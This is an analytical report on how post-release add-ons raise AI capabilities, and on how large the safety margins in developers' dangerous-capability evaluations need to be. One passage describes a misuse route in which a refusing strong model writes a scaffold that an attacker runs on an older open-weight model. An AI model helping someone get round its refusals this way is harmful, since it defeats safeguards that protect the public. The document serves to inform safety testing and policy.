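Testers can underestimate the effect of larger token budgets if they look only at the top of a general benchmark's range. The tiny gain on SWE-Bench Pro, for example, doesn't show that hacking agents would gain little, because that comparison started from 16 million tokens. AISI found that performance on software tasks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line, is more similar to the hacking tests. Raising its budget from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens added only 1.3 points,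 but McFadyen and colleagues found that all six models were still improving at the end. Testers can therefore use software benchmarks to predict that larger budgets will help with hacking, but not to predict the budget at which the gains will stop.

Larger token budgets may help with some biology tasks more than others. McFadyen and colleagues found almost no gain on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, when they raised the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work. If so, larger budgets should help more with biological design that software can check than with advice on laboratory work. None of the biology studies above tests this by changing only the token budget.

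On hacking tasks, as on general ones, replacing a poor scaffold helped much more than improving a good one. But AISI gained nearly 10 points over its own best scaffold on hacking tasks, whereas METR found that neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly beat its own scaffolds on general tasks. This fits the idea that developers have left more room for improvement in hacking, though the two tests used different models and tasks.

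There is little evidence on how much skill files help with hacking. They raised scores on SkillsBench's cybersecurity tasks slightly more than the benchmark's average, but those tasks included defensive work such as detecting intrusions. Natural science gained the most of any field, so expert instructions could plausibly help a great deal in biology, but none of the biology studies above compares the same model with and without such instructions. A developer who wants to claim that a model can't help with dangerous biology would need to make that comparison.

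## How gains grow after a model is released

A test of a model with its add-ons covers only the add-ons that exist at the time. Measuring how much later ones contribute would require keeping the model's weights fixed and recording the best score anyone had obtained with it by each date. The growth since release is the current best score minus the best score at release. The best score can't fall, because a worse scaffold doesn't erase a better result. If it stays level, either the model can't score higher without retraining or people have stopped trying to raise its score.

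### Why such records are rare

When a better model comes out, people who build scaffolds usually switch to it and stop trying to improve the old model's results. Claude 3.5 models dominated the public SWE-bench entries that *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) counted. In *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), which covers 212 entries from 77 submitters, the best results used Claude 4 Sonnet. Developers also withdraw old closed models, and outsiders then can't add new results for them.

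The scores that exist are hard to compare. One model name can refer to several sets of weights, as with the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in 2024. Developers also test on different sets of tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench checked by human reviewers, has 500 tasks, but according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of them and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. A system that solves 350 of the 500 tasks scores 70.0%, but it would score 73.4% on 477 tasks if the 23 omitted tasks were all among those it failed.

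SWE-bench's full leaderboard mixes simple agent loops with systems that make many attempts and review them. Its "bash only" track is more controlled, but it varies the model and keeps the scaffold fixed, so it can't show how a given model's score improves with new scaffolds.

Leaked tasks are another problem, and Epoch AI rates the risk for SWE-bench Verified as high. Tasks leaked after training can't affect fixed weights, so a leak in the training data raises the starting score more than the later growth. But leaks can also inflate later growth, because a scaffold with web search might find the published fix, and a developer who has studied the public tasks can tune a scaffold to them. Leaks also distort comparisons with newer models, whose training data is more likely to include the answers.

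### Records for three older models

The best series of scores for fixed models comes from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, by Lifland, Becker and Campos, collects published scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with successive add-ons. Both models are long obsolete.

| Add-on | Method published | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Computation per problem |
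|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 48.1% | 79% | 1 |
| CodeT (choosing among programs with tests the model writes) | July 2022 | | 81.1% | 32 |
| ReAct | October 2022 | 56.9% | | Unknown |
| Parsel with CodeT | December 2022 | | 85.1% | 32 |
| Reflexion (revising after written self-criticism) | March 2023 | 68.1% | 91.0% | about 30 |
| LATS | October 2023 | 86.9% | 94.4% | 80 to 168 |

Only part of this growth came after release. ReAct already existed when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in late 2022, so growth over the following year started from ReAct's score of 56.9% and reached 86.9%, a gain of 30 percentage points. Parsel with CodeT was already available when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the gain by October was about 9 points, which removed roughly three-fifths of the remaining failures.

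Both figures are uncertain. Four papers reported GPT-4's score without add-ons, and their results ranged from 67% to 87%. That 20-point range is larger than the gain from adding LATS to the average. LATS also used far more computation than the earlier methods, which accounts for some of the growth.

Results from an even older OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, suggest where the growth came from. In July 2022 it solved 47.0% of the problems on one attempt. Given 100 attempts, it wrote at least one correct program for 92.1% of them, but CodeT picked out a correct one for only 65.8%. Better selection alone could therefore have added another 26 points, and a tester could have seen this at the time. In a safety test, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in many attempts is a useful warning of what later scaffolds might achieve. Later scaffolds can still exceed that share, because they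 can also help a model write programs that it would never have produced by retrying.

The SWE-bench records don't allow a series like this. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a simple scaffold, which had a command line, a Python tool and a file editor, with limits of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Among the public entries they knew used the same model, the best scored 62.2%. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists an intermediate score of 38.0%.

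These scores did not rise over time. The 62.2% entry dates from 2024, the year Anthropic released the model, and Pimpale and colleagues published their lower score in February 2025. The scores do show how much effort mattered. Pimpale and colleagues note that the best scaffolds typically give the model more tools or computation, and often use prompts written for the benchmark, with separate stages for finding the bug, writing tests and retrying. If 62.2% was near the model's limit, most of the gain came within months of release. But the score may equally have stayed there because people stopped trying to raise it.

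OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reported in August 2024 that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks with Agentless, an open-source scaffold. This was double its previous score on the original benchmark, but the increase doesn't show that gains grew after release, because OpenAI had just removed the faulty tasks.

### The shrinking lead of the best scaffolds

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares the strongest model in a minimal ReAct scaffold at each date with the strongest agent that anyone had built using an external scaffold. External scaffolds had their largest lead in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate on SWE-bench by almost 40%. AISI does not specify whether this increase is relative or in percentage points. In its most recent tests, the gap was narrowing.

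AISI does not identify the cause. Scaffolds may be losing their effect as models improve, or the benchmark may be nearly saturated, leaving the best agents little room to improve. A third possibility is that scaffold developers need time to catch up with each new model, in which case the lead would reopen a few months after each release.

Saturation alone probably can't explain it. Even in log-odds, published SWE-bench scores vary less between scaffolds for newer Claude models than for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although that comparison includes few scaffolds. To distinguish the other two explanations, someone would have to keep building scaffolds for one model after its successor came out.

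Pimpale and colleagues had expected the lead to last. They used release dates to predict ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and then used those ratings to predict benchmark scores. For January 2026, they forecast a score on SWE-bench Verified of 54% based on their own simple scaffold and 87% when they included the best public results, a gap of 33 points.

The low forecast was too low. SWE-bench's own mini-SWE-agent, about 100 lines of Python, reached 65% in July 2025, six months ahead of the forecast date. It differs from the scaffold in the forecast but is at least as simple. So the lead shrank partly because models in simple scaffolds improved faster than the earlier trend implied. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this could happen, because their method left out the extra computation that the new reasoning models use.

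Their forecasts for Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, were much closer together, at 55% and 66%. They thought this was probably because people had put far less effort into Cybench. A small gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds can therefore mean that nobody has tried very hard yet, which is the more likely explanation for most dangerous capabilities.

### A forecast of growth in compute-equivalent gain

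Lifland and colleagues tried to estimate the rate of growth directly. They published their draft in March 2024 as part of work for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks. They wanted to know how much more capable an openly released or stolen model would become as people found new enhancements for it. Starting from Davidson and colleagues' list, they worked as follows:

1. Adjust each published CEG to suit an "average task". WebGPT's figure for question answering, which they put at 20, became 8 because they judged that it would help with about two kinds of task in five.
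2. Combine the enhancements within each of five categories, with a discount for overlap. Few-shot prompting had a CEG of 26 and chain of thought had 3, but together they counted as 45 instead of 78.
3. Sort the five category totals from largest to smallest. Keep the largest as it is, raise the next to the power 0.6, the one after that to 0.6², and so on, then multiply them all together.
4. Repeat this for each date and fit a line to the logarithm of the result.

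The line implies that the enhancements available each year were worth ten times as much training compute as those available the year before. This estimate uses a discount of 0.6, which was largely a guess. With a discount of 0.3, the growth was about fourfold a year, and with 0.8 it was about fortyfold.

Much of this growth came from fine-tuning. With every technique included, the formula gives a total CEG that rises from 26 in May 2020 to about 45,000 in October 2023, or roughly ninefold a year. With only the techniques that leave the weights unchanged (prompting, majority voting and the scaffolds), the total rises to about 500, or about 2.4-fold a year. Even that estimate depends heavily on the starting value of 26 for few-shot prompting, which had a CEG of only 1 to 2 on six other tasks.

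Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take their number too seriously, and concluded the data were insufficient. The biggest gap was evidence on how enhancements combine. For example, they had assumed LATS would largely replace ReAct, but on HotpotQA the two together had a CEG of about 1,800, slightly more than the 1,600 expected if each kept its full effect. This was a single case, but if other combinations work equally well, the discount for overlap is far too large.

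Their trend line also combined published gains from models of different sizes, on benchmarks that the inventors of each technique had chosen, so it didn't follow any one model. Newer techniques tended to use more computation, so part of the trend was growth in the use of computation. Returns on a single model must also diminish eventually. Lifland and colleagues thought it practically impossible for any enhancement to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which would limit GPT-2's total gain on that task.

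They recommended testing enhancements on a fixed model, alone and in combination, and forecasting scores on dangerous tasks directly instead of converting them into compute. These data can't support using a tenfold yearly gain in a risk assessment.

### Out-of-date tests

Many papers also test models that are already behind, which makes it harder to follow a model's progress through the research literature. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured this lag for studies in medicine, law, coding, education and science. It compared the models in each paper with the best public model at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150.

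The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points. (An earlier version of the audit, which Starace cites, put it at 10.85.) Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the median paper was about nine months behind the frontier. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate many of the test dates behind the nine-month figure, because most papers did not give them. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model listed in the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months. Researchers who record their test dates may be more careful to use recent models, so the typical lag could be anywhere between the two figures.

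This lag measures how out of date the tested models were, not growth from add-ons. The index ranks models, so a paper that tested an old model in an excellent scaffold would have the same gap as one that tested it in a chat window. But the audit helps explain why fixed-model records are so hard to assemble. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. A score without that information can't go on a model's record, because nobody can tell which add-ons produced it.

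### Scaffolds built by stronger models

Older models get little attention because human effort is scarce, but that could change if newer models build scaffolds for them. Automatic prompt search already replaces some human work on wording. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to whole scaffolds by having a "builder" model write one for a weaker "target" model, GPT-5.4-mini, whose weights stayed fixed.

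The tasks came from four benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. The builder received 195 questions with answers and could test its scaffold on them as it worked. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on the full set of 3,900 questions. Without a scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy was 0.49. All 57 scaffolds raised it, to 0.76 on average and 0.91 at best. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 without a scaffold.

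GPT-5.4-mini could also build scaffolds for itself. When the builders worked in Codex, its own scaffolds raised its accuracy by 0.17, while scaffolds from the other builders raised it by 0.31. In Cursor, another coding product, the gains were 0.22 and 0.27. The Codex comparison covers nine runs and only two other builders, Codex-5.3 and GPT-5.5. Codex-5.3 did no better than GPT-5.4-mini on average across the study, so nearly all of the other builders' advantage in Codex came from GPT-5.5.

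The target model also scored higher when the model building its scaffold used more reasoning effort. It scored 0.71 with scaffolds that Claude Opus 4.7 built at low effort and 0.86 with those built at the highest effort. This suggests that an old model's best score could keep rising as scaffold-building models improve, even if no person works on the old model.

But many of the scaffolds improved the score by answering questions without the target. The builders found regularities in the questions and wrote ordinary code to answer them. Scaffolds that answered a larger share of questions this way tended to score higher. In one run, Opus wrote a program that scored 0.88 and answered essentially every question without the target, GPT-5.4-mini, so the target's weights contributed almost nothing to that result. Qian and colleagues' suggestion that scaffolds mainly recover ability the target already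 has can't apply to questions the target never saw.

The method worked best on questions built from templates, and it may transfer poorly to less regular work. On BigToM, the most regular of the four benchmarks, code and rules answered about 94% of questions. A human-designed scaffold for theory-of-mind problems still did slightly better than the best automatic one, at 0.94. Stronger target models also gained less. Five builders raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 0.26 on average but Gemini 3.5 Flash's by only 0.11, and each lowered Gemini's score on at least one benchmark.

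Someone with access to a strong model that can build scaffolds would often do better to give it the task directly. For misuse, using two models matters most when the strong model refuses a dangerous task but will write a general-purpose scaffold, which the attacker then runs with an older open-weight model. Qian and colleagues did not test anything like this.

### Gains that training absorbs

Gains could also grow more slowly after release, because developers now train models to do much of what scaffolds used to make them do. Early models needed a prompt to reason step by step and worked examples to use tools, but current models do both without this help. This would explain why METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own scaffolds, and why a 100-line scaffold can score well on SWE-bench.

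Absorption leaves a released model's ceiling unchanged, but it makes later models start closer to theirs, at least on tasks that developers train for. A growth rate measured on GPT-3.5, which gained 30 points on HumanEval in about a year, is therefore probably too high for a current model's coding. It could still be about right for a task that developers have neglected or deliberately kept out of training.

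Training can't build all of these gains into a model. It can't supply data that only some users hold, and a model provably can't complete some searches with only a short chain of reasoning. Larger token budgets may become more valuable as models improve, since AISI found that newer models gained more from them on hacking tasks than older ones did.

### The dispute over a hidden overhang

Some researchers say models have a "capability overhang" if they can do much more than anyone has yet got them to do. When GPT-4 came out, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything the model could do, and that people would discover this over the coming years (quoted in Willison, 2023).

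Gabriel Alfour argued on the forum LessWrong, when GPT-5 was a leading model, that models still have a large overhang of untapped ability and that people consistently underestimate it. In Alfour's view, companies put their effort into the next model before they have explored the current one. An hour spent learning to write better prompts still improves results greatly, and Alfour took this as a sign that developers have not found most of what their models can do. Alfour also argued that people should not be reassured when they can't think of an untapped ability, because in three years they will know much better how to use today's models, just as they now know better how to use those of three years ago. By this argument, a safety test would be adequate only if the testers were better at elicitation than all the researchers of the next several years.

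Critics replied that the overhang had probably shrunk or held steady since GPT-4. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, already draws out much of what the model can do on the kinds of tasks it covers. One critic proposed limiting the uncertainty by measuring how well a model does on tasks that developers train for heavily, then assuming that better elicitation could bring it to the same level on messier ones. Others argued from experience that current models fail at hard programming because they reason poorly, and that no scaffold would fix this. They added that Claude Opus 4 scored about 67% on SWE-bench with only a command line, close to the 74% it reached with more help.

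For software, the evidence mostly supports the critics. The highest known score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 was 62.2%, after many teams had worked on it. By July 2025, a newer model in a minimal scaffold had passed that score. People who waited for the next model gained about as much as those who had worked on scaffolds for months, with far less work.

The critics' case is weaker on computation, where the disagreement is partly about what counts as an overhang. One critic did not count very large spending on each task because it is so inefficient. Another thought such spending might be worth 6 to 12 months of progress but would be impractically expensive. AISI has since found that larger token budgets let the best models complete much longer hacking tasks, at a cost an attacker could easily afford.

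The critic who thought the overall overhang had not grown made an exception for biology. That critic found it plausible that moderate elicitation would make models much more helpful for building biological weapons, and that open-weight models are therefore more dangerous than they appear.

Another participant objected to the proposed limit itself because it assumes that elicitation will work about as well on future models as on current ones. If the methods gradually fail as models advance, tests will increasingly underestimate what the models can do, and the testers may see no sign of it.

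One critic suggested settling the matter by testing whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's if people used every available add-on. Lifland and colleagues had called for much the same experiment. Open-weight models make it practical because their weights remain available and don't change. A tester could rerun a model released in 2025 on a private set of hacking tasks with new scaffolds as they appear, once with the original token budget and once with a larger one, to separate the effect of better methods from that of higher spending.

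## How large a safety margin an inability claim needs

Experiments like that take months or years, but a developer has to decide on release day whether a model is far enough below a danger threshold. The developer's tests may already fall short of what the best existing add-ons could achieve, and people will keep improving those add-ons for as long as they can use the model. The safety margin has to cover both effects and the large uncertainty in estimates of them.

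This exposure lasts indefinitely if a model's weights are openly released or stolen. If outsiders can reach the model only through an API, an interface to the developer's servers, the exposure ends when the developer retests or withdraws the model.

A developer can also hold a model back. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Such a pause keeps the public from building scaffolds around a model, but the company's staff can still build them, and so could someone who stole the model.

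### A condition in units of training compute

The parts of the margin are easiest to combine as compute-equivalent gains, the factors by which training compute would have to grow to match each improvement. Five quantities matter:

- *R* is the distance to the threshold. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow for the model, with the add-ons used in the test, to become dangerous.
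- *E* is the present shortfall, meaning the gain from switching to the best add-ons that already exist.
- *G* is the factor by which the value of the best add-ons grows each year.
- *t* is the number of years for which people can use the model.
- *U* is an allowance for uncertainty, equal to 1 if the other estimates are exactly right and larger if they may be wrong.

Suppose the tested system performs like a model trained with compute *C*. The threshold is then at *R* × *C*. On release day, a user with the best existing add-ons can get the performance of *E* × *C*, and after *t* years the best users can get *E* × *G*^*t* × *C*. The inability claim holds while that is below *R* × *C*. Dividing both sides by *C* and including the allowance for uncertainty gives:

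*R* > *E* × *G*^*t* × *U*

Suppose *R* = 6, *E* = 2, *G* = 3 and *U* = 1. On release day, the best existing add-ons use up a factor of 2, which leaves a factor of 3. One year of growth uses up the rest, and the claim no longer holds.

The table shows how large *R* must be for other growth rates and periods, again with *E* = 2 and no allowance for uncertainty.

| Time exposed | *G* = 1.5 | *G* = 3 | *G* = 9 |
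|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 6 months | 2.4 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 1 year | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 3 years | 6.8 | 54 | about 1,460 |

If an inability claim has to hold for only a few months, most of the margin covers the present shortfall, because the growth rate hardly matters over that time. The growth rate matters far more than anything else when the claim has to hold for three years.

The right growth rate also depends on who has the weights. If outsiders have them, *E* and *G* have to include fine-tuning. If the model is available only through an API without fine-tuning, *E* and *G* need only cover add-ons. The formula that Lifland and colleagues used implied growth of about 2.4-fold a year for methods that leave the weights unchanged and about ninefold a year with fine-tuning included. These rates are very rough, but they would use up the margin in the example after about 15 months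 without fine-tuning and 6 months with it.

With openly released weights, *t* has no limit, so any fixed margin eventually fails if *G* stays above 1. In practice, the gains from one set of weights must eventually level off. The developer would then need *R* to exceed the total gain anyone will ever achieve, which nobody knows how to estimate.

A developer could argue instead that the exposure stops mattering once other models can do the same. That might show that the release adds little harm, but it does not make the inability claim true. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, treats this as a separate type of argument. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any decision to go ahead in which this argument plays a major role.

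### How much to allow for uncertainty

Setting *U* to 1 assumes that the developer knows the other quantities exactly. Suppose that the estimates of *R*, *E* and one year's growth are each within a factor of 2 of the truth about two-thirds of the time. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the typical combined error is a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3. To be 95% confident that the claim will hold for a year, the developer would need a *U* of about 7. In the example above, *R* would then have to be about 43 instead of 6.

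The allowance should also grow with time, because an error in the growth rate compounds. If *G* is really 4.5 and the developer assumed 3, the estimate is too low by a factor of 1.5 after one year and 3.4 after three years.

The error is probably larger than a factor of two. Published estimates of the CEG for a single prompting method have differed by more than that between benchmarks, and there are no good estimates of *G* for dangerous tasks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, similarly thinks the risk of losing control of AI is hard to bound confidently, even over a period of months.

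### Why gains may not multiply

The condition multiplies the gains together, which assumes that each add-on keeps its full value when combined with the others. Add-ons often lose value in combination because two of them may fix the same failures. Suppose a model solves 40 tasks out of 100, and a code interpreter and a skill file each raise this to 70 when used alone. Using both gives 70 if they fix the same 30 failures and 100 if they fix entirely different ones. Multiplying their CEGs would predict about 89, assuming that log-odds rise linearly with the logarithm of compute.

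A later add-on may also replace an earlier one. For example, a new scaffold that manages memory well makes an older memory tool redundant, so the scaffold's gain over a plain model includes most of the older tool's gain. Multiplying *E* by *G* would then count part of the improvement twice, and the true margin would be larger than calculated.

Multiplying the CEGs of two add-ons can also underestimate their combined gain. Suppose an attack has two steps and the model succeeds at each 10% of the time, so it completes the attack 1% of the time. One add-on raises the success rate of the first step to 90%, and another does the same for the second step. Either add-on alone raises the overall rate to 9%, a gain of 8 percentage points, but together they raise it to 81%, a gain of 80 points. The combined gain is also larger than the sum of the separate gains on the log-odds scale, so multiplying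 the CEGs would underestimate it.

This pattern is especially worrying for long attacks, where one missing skill can hide progress on all the others. A tester who tries add-ons one at a time could find small gains from each and wrongly conclude that the model is far from the threshold. Measuring *E* with all the promising add-ons together is safer, along with a few smaller combinations in case some interfere with each other. Testers then need to multiply separate gains only for add-ons that don't exist yet.

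### The same calculation in test scores

Most safety tests report scores, and converting these into compute adds another source of error. A developer can avoid this by adding an expected gain directly to the score. Suppose a model scores 30% on a test of a dangerous skill, and the developer has decided that 50% would be dangerous. Expert-written skill files raised scores on SkillsBench by 16.6 points on average. Adding that gives 46.6%, so the model passes. But the configuration that benefited most gained 25.7 points, and adding that instead gives 55.7%, so the model fails.

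The larger figure is better for a safety claim. An attacker can try several scaffolds and keep whichever works best, so a claim that holds only for an average configuration is not much use. Luck probably inflates the largest of 18 results somewhat, but this error makes the claim more cautious.

Gains could exceed even the largest figure, which is an average over 87 tasks. Skill files added more than 60 points on some of those tasks, and a dangerous task that the model fails because it lacks one specialist procedure could improve by as much. The figure also covers only skill files, which an attacker might combine with a larger token budget. However, SkillsBench's choice of tasks favoured large gains, so the average gain on dangerous tasks not chosen that way could be much smaller.

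The unit of measurement matters too. The table applies the same two gains to a model that starts at 30% and to one that starts at 5%, with each gain expressed in percentage points, as a normalised gain and as a change in log-odds.

| How the gain carries over | 30% + mean gain | 30% + largest gain | 5% + mean gain | 5% + largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 46.6% | 55.7% | 21.6% | 30.7% |
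| Normalised gain | 47.6% | 56.7% | 28.9% | 41.3% |
| Log-odds | 46.0% | 55.3% | 9.5% | 13.2% |

For the model at 30%, the three methods give similar results because SkillsBench configurations started from similar scores. For the model at 5%, the results differ by a factor of three. If the danger threshold were 20%, that model would fail under the first two methods and pass under the third. Models start from scores this low on many dangerous-capability tests, and there is no strong reason to trust any one method over the others.

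Random error in the original score may be as large as the margin. With the mean gain applied, the model that scored 30% passes by only 3.4 points. On a test of 40 tasks, the standard error of the score is about 7 points, so the model's true score could easily be high enough to fail. The tester would need about 490 tasks to be 95% confident that the true score was below 33.4%, and few dangerous-capability tests have nearly that many.

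A developer can avoid most of these problems by having specialists write skill files for the dangerous tasks and measuring how much the files improve the model's performance on them. This takes more work than borrowing a figure from another benchmark, but a borrowed figure may not apply to the dangerous tasks. With a direct measurement, the margin has to cover only what the specialists missed and what people develop later.

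### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a numerical margin of this kind. The first version, from September 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research group. The policy therefore called for warning signs well before a model became dangerous, with a buffer of six times the effective compute. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as raw computation, so a sixfold increase means the improvement expected from training the original model with six times as much computation.

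The policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so growth in compute could use up a factor of 4 of that buffer between rounds, leaving a factor of 1.5 for everything else. The policy also called for tests every three months. If add-ons improved threefold a year, three months of improvement would use up a factor of 1.3, leaving about 1.14 for weak elicitation and uncertainty combined. The buffer would then have been enough only if Anthropic's testers had been getting nearly all the capability they could out of the model.

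In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It considered the risk of having substantially underestimated the model's capabilities low. The company also admitted that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not confidently predict a buffer with its methods, so staff had relied on observation and rough forecasts. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but noted that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

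Version 2.0, which took effect that month, dropped the sixfold buffer and a rule about devoting 1% of compute to elicitation. Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine precisely how large a buffer should be. The company still hoped to have such a number eventually.

The version 2 series of Anthropic's policy relied on regular retesting and a broader judgement. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment if a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last model to receive one, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for the second trigger because it had no measure of how much those improvements raised capability.

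The two triggers worked separately, so a model with 3.9 times the effective compute and just under six months of new add-ons would set off neither. If gains from add-ons grew threefold a year, the combined improvement could be almost sevenfold, more than the old buffer. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer could still order a full assessment at any time.

In that assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". It had to do four things:

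1. Identify the most likely and most serious ways in which someone could use the model to cause harm.
2. Provide strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that flaws in the tests did not explain its failures.
3. Show that researchers could not get useful results from a version without safety training, even with the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts that a realistic attacker might use.
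4. Make an informal forecast of how much elicitation and further training would improve the results before the next round of tests.

These requirements address the present shortfall in the third step and future growth in the fourth. The policy also included headroom in case someone stole the model in the months after testing or modified it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products. But "widely accessible" covered only techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or extensive custom infrastructure. The headroom therefore did not cover a government that combined a stolen model with classified data. Anthropic also conceded that future effects were very difficult to estimate.

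For automated AI research, version 2.2 used a different kind of margin. Anthropic could rule out both thresholds by showing that a model had not reached an easier checkpoint, completing a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This margin doesn't have to be converted into compute, and the gap between such tasks and a researcher's whole job is easy to understand. But once models pass the checkpoint, the margin is gone and the developer has to test for the real threshold.

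Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 and, according to Anthropic, was still current in early December. It has no numerical buffer and no specific rules for elicitation. The sixfold figure and the fourfold and six-month triggers for retesting appear only in the changelog. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its evidence on capabilities and safeguards and arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model between reports.

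The threshold for automated AI research still depends partly on forecasting. One way to cross it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. The policy's example is a company whose effective compute had been growing ninefold a year and then grew 81-fold. Because an expectation is enough, Anthropic can cross the threshold before any model demonstrates the capability. This partly serves as a safety margin, but an outsider can't check an expectation as they could check a number.

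### Elicitation and margin rules elsewhere

Other developers and regulators have also mostly set principles instead of numbers. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, comes closest to the condition above. Developers who sign it must include a safety margin when they decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. The margin must account for capability improvements after the assessment, weak elicitation during it, and the possibility that safeguards will fail. The Code does not specify the size of the margin, but it requires testers to match the elicitation skills of realistic attackers and to use scaffolds and tools equivalent to those the model will be used with.

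OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires tests with the best available scaffolds, on a version of the model that rarely refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers may also need to fine-tune the model. The framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, since scaffolds keep improving. OpenAI says its assessments account for this, but the framework sets no fixed allowance.

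Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, first set numerical testing intervals and later dropped them. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The company's 2025 framework instead uses early-warning tests, each with an alert threshold that should flag a model that may become dangerous before the next round of testing. The safety margin then depends on how much the company expects the model to improve between rounds.

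METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines offer a practical way to estimate the present shortfall. Testers read through failed attempts and separate real failures from spurious ones, such as refusals or badly formatted tool calls, which modest extra work could probably fix. If a model solves 30 of 100 tasks and 12 of its 70 failures look spurious, a cautious tester could count those 12 as successes and report 42%. This method uses evidence from the actual test instead of a gain measured on another benchmark, but it can't reveal abilities that would only appear with a very different scaffold.

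The frameworks are consistent about what a margin should cover, and they call for testers at least as skilled as a plausible attacker. None of them currently includes a figure that an outsider could use to judge whether a particular model was far enough from the threshold.

### Fixed margins, retesting and precautionary safeguards

Unlike principles, a fixed margin is something the developer commits to before seeing the results, which makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient score when a launch is close. But a small margin can give false confidence, and a large one burdens the developer. In the policy's example, effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold margin would trigger a warning about 10 months before a developer's models reached the threshold. The 43-fold margin needed for 95% confidence in the earlier calculation would trigger it about 21 months before,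 and the developer would have to treat several generations of harmless models as potentially dangerous.

Retesting replaces some of the guesswork with measurement. If the developer in the earlier example (*R* = 6, *E* = 2, *G* = 3) retests every six months, the model needs an *R* above 3.5 at release to last until the next test, so it passes. Six months later, the testers have better add-ons and find that *R* has fallen to 3.5. That is too low to last another six months, so the developer has to withdraw the model or add safeguards.

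In that case, retesting did not make the model last any longer than a correct forecast would have allowed, but retesting helps when the forecast is wrong. The model would have kept passing for two years if add-ons had improved only 1.5-fold a year. If they had improved ninefold a year, the best users would have reached the threshold just as the first retest began, and testing every three months would have given an earlier warning.

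This works only if the testers keep up with outside progress. If they reuse last year's scaffold, *R* will appear unchanged, and they won't notice that the gap between their results and everyone else's is growing.

Testing more often may also make each test worse. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six because the shorter one had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. In 2024 it finished one round three days late so that staff could improve their elicitation. Running a quick automated test every month and a thorough one twice a year might partly avoid this conflict.

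The third option is to act as if the model has already crossed the threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required this whenever the company could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic expected that there might be long periods when staff could neither show that a model was close to a threshold nor rule it out. This happened in May 2025, when the company had not determined that Claude Opus 4 could help people make chemical or biological weapons but applied stronger safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule that out.

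This approach removes the need to estimate *E* and *G* for the threshold in question, which makes it the most robust response to poor measurements. Its drawbacks are that it may restrict users unnecessarily and that it depends on safeguards that work. Filters and account bans protect an API model, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without them. For an open release, acting as if the model were dangerous would usually mean not releasing it.

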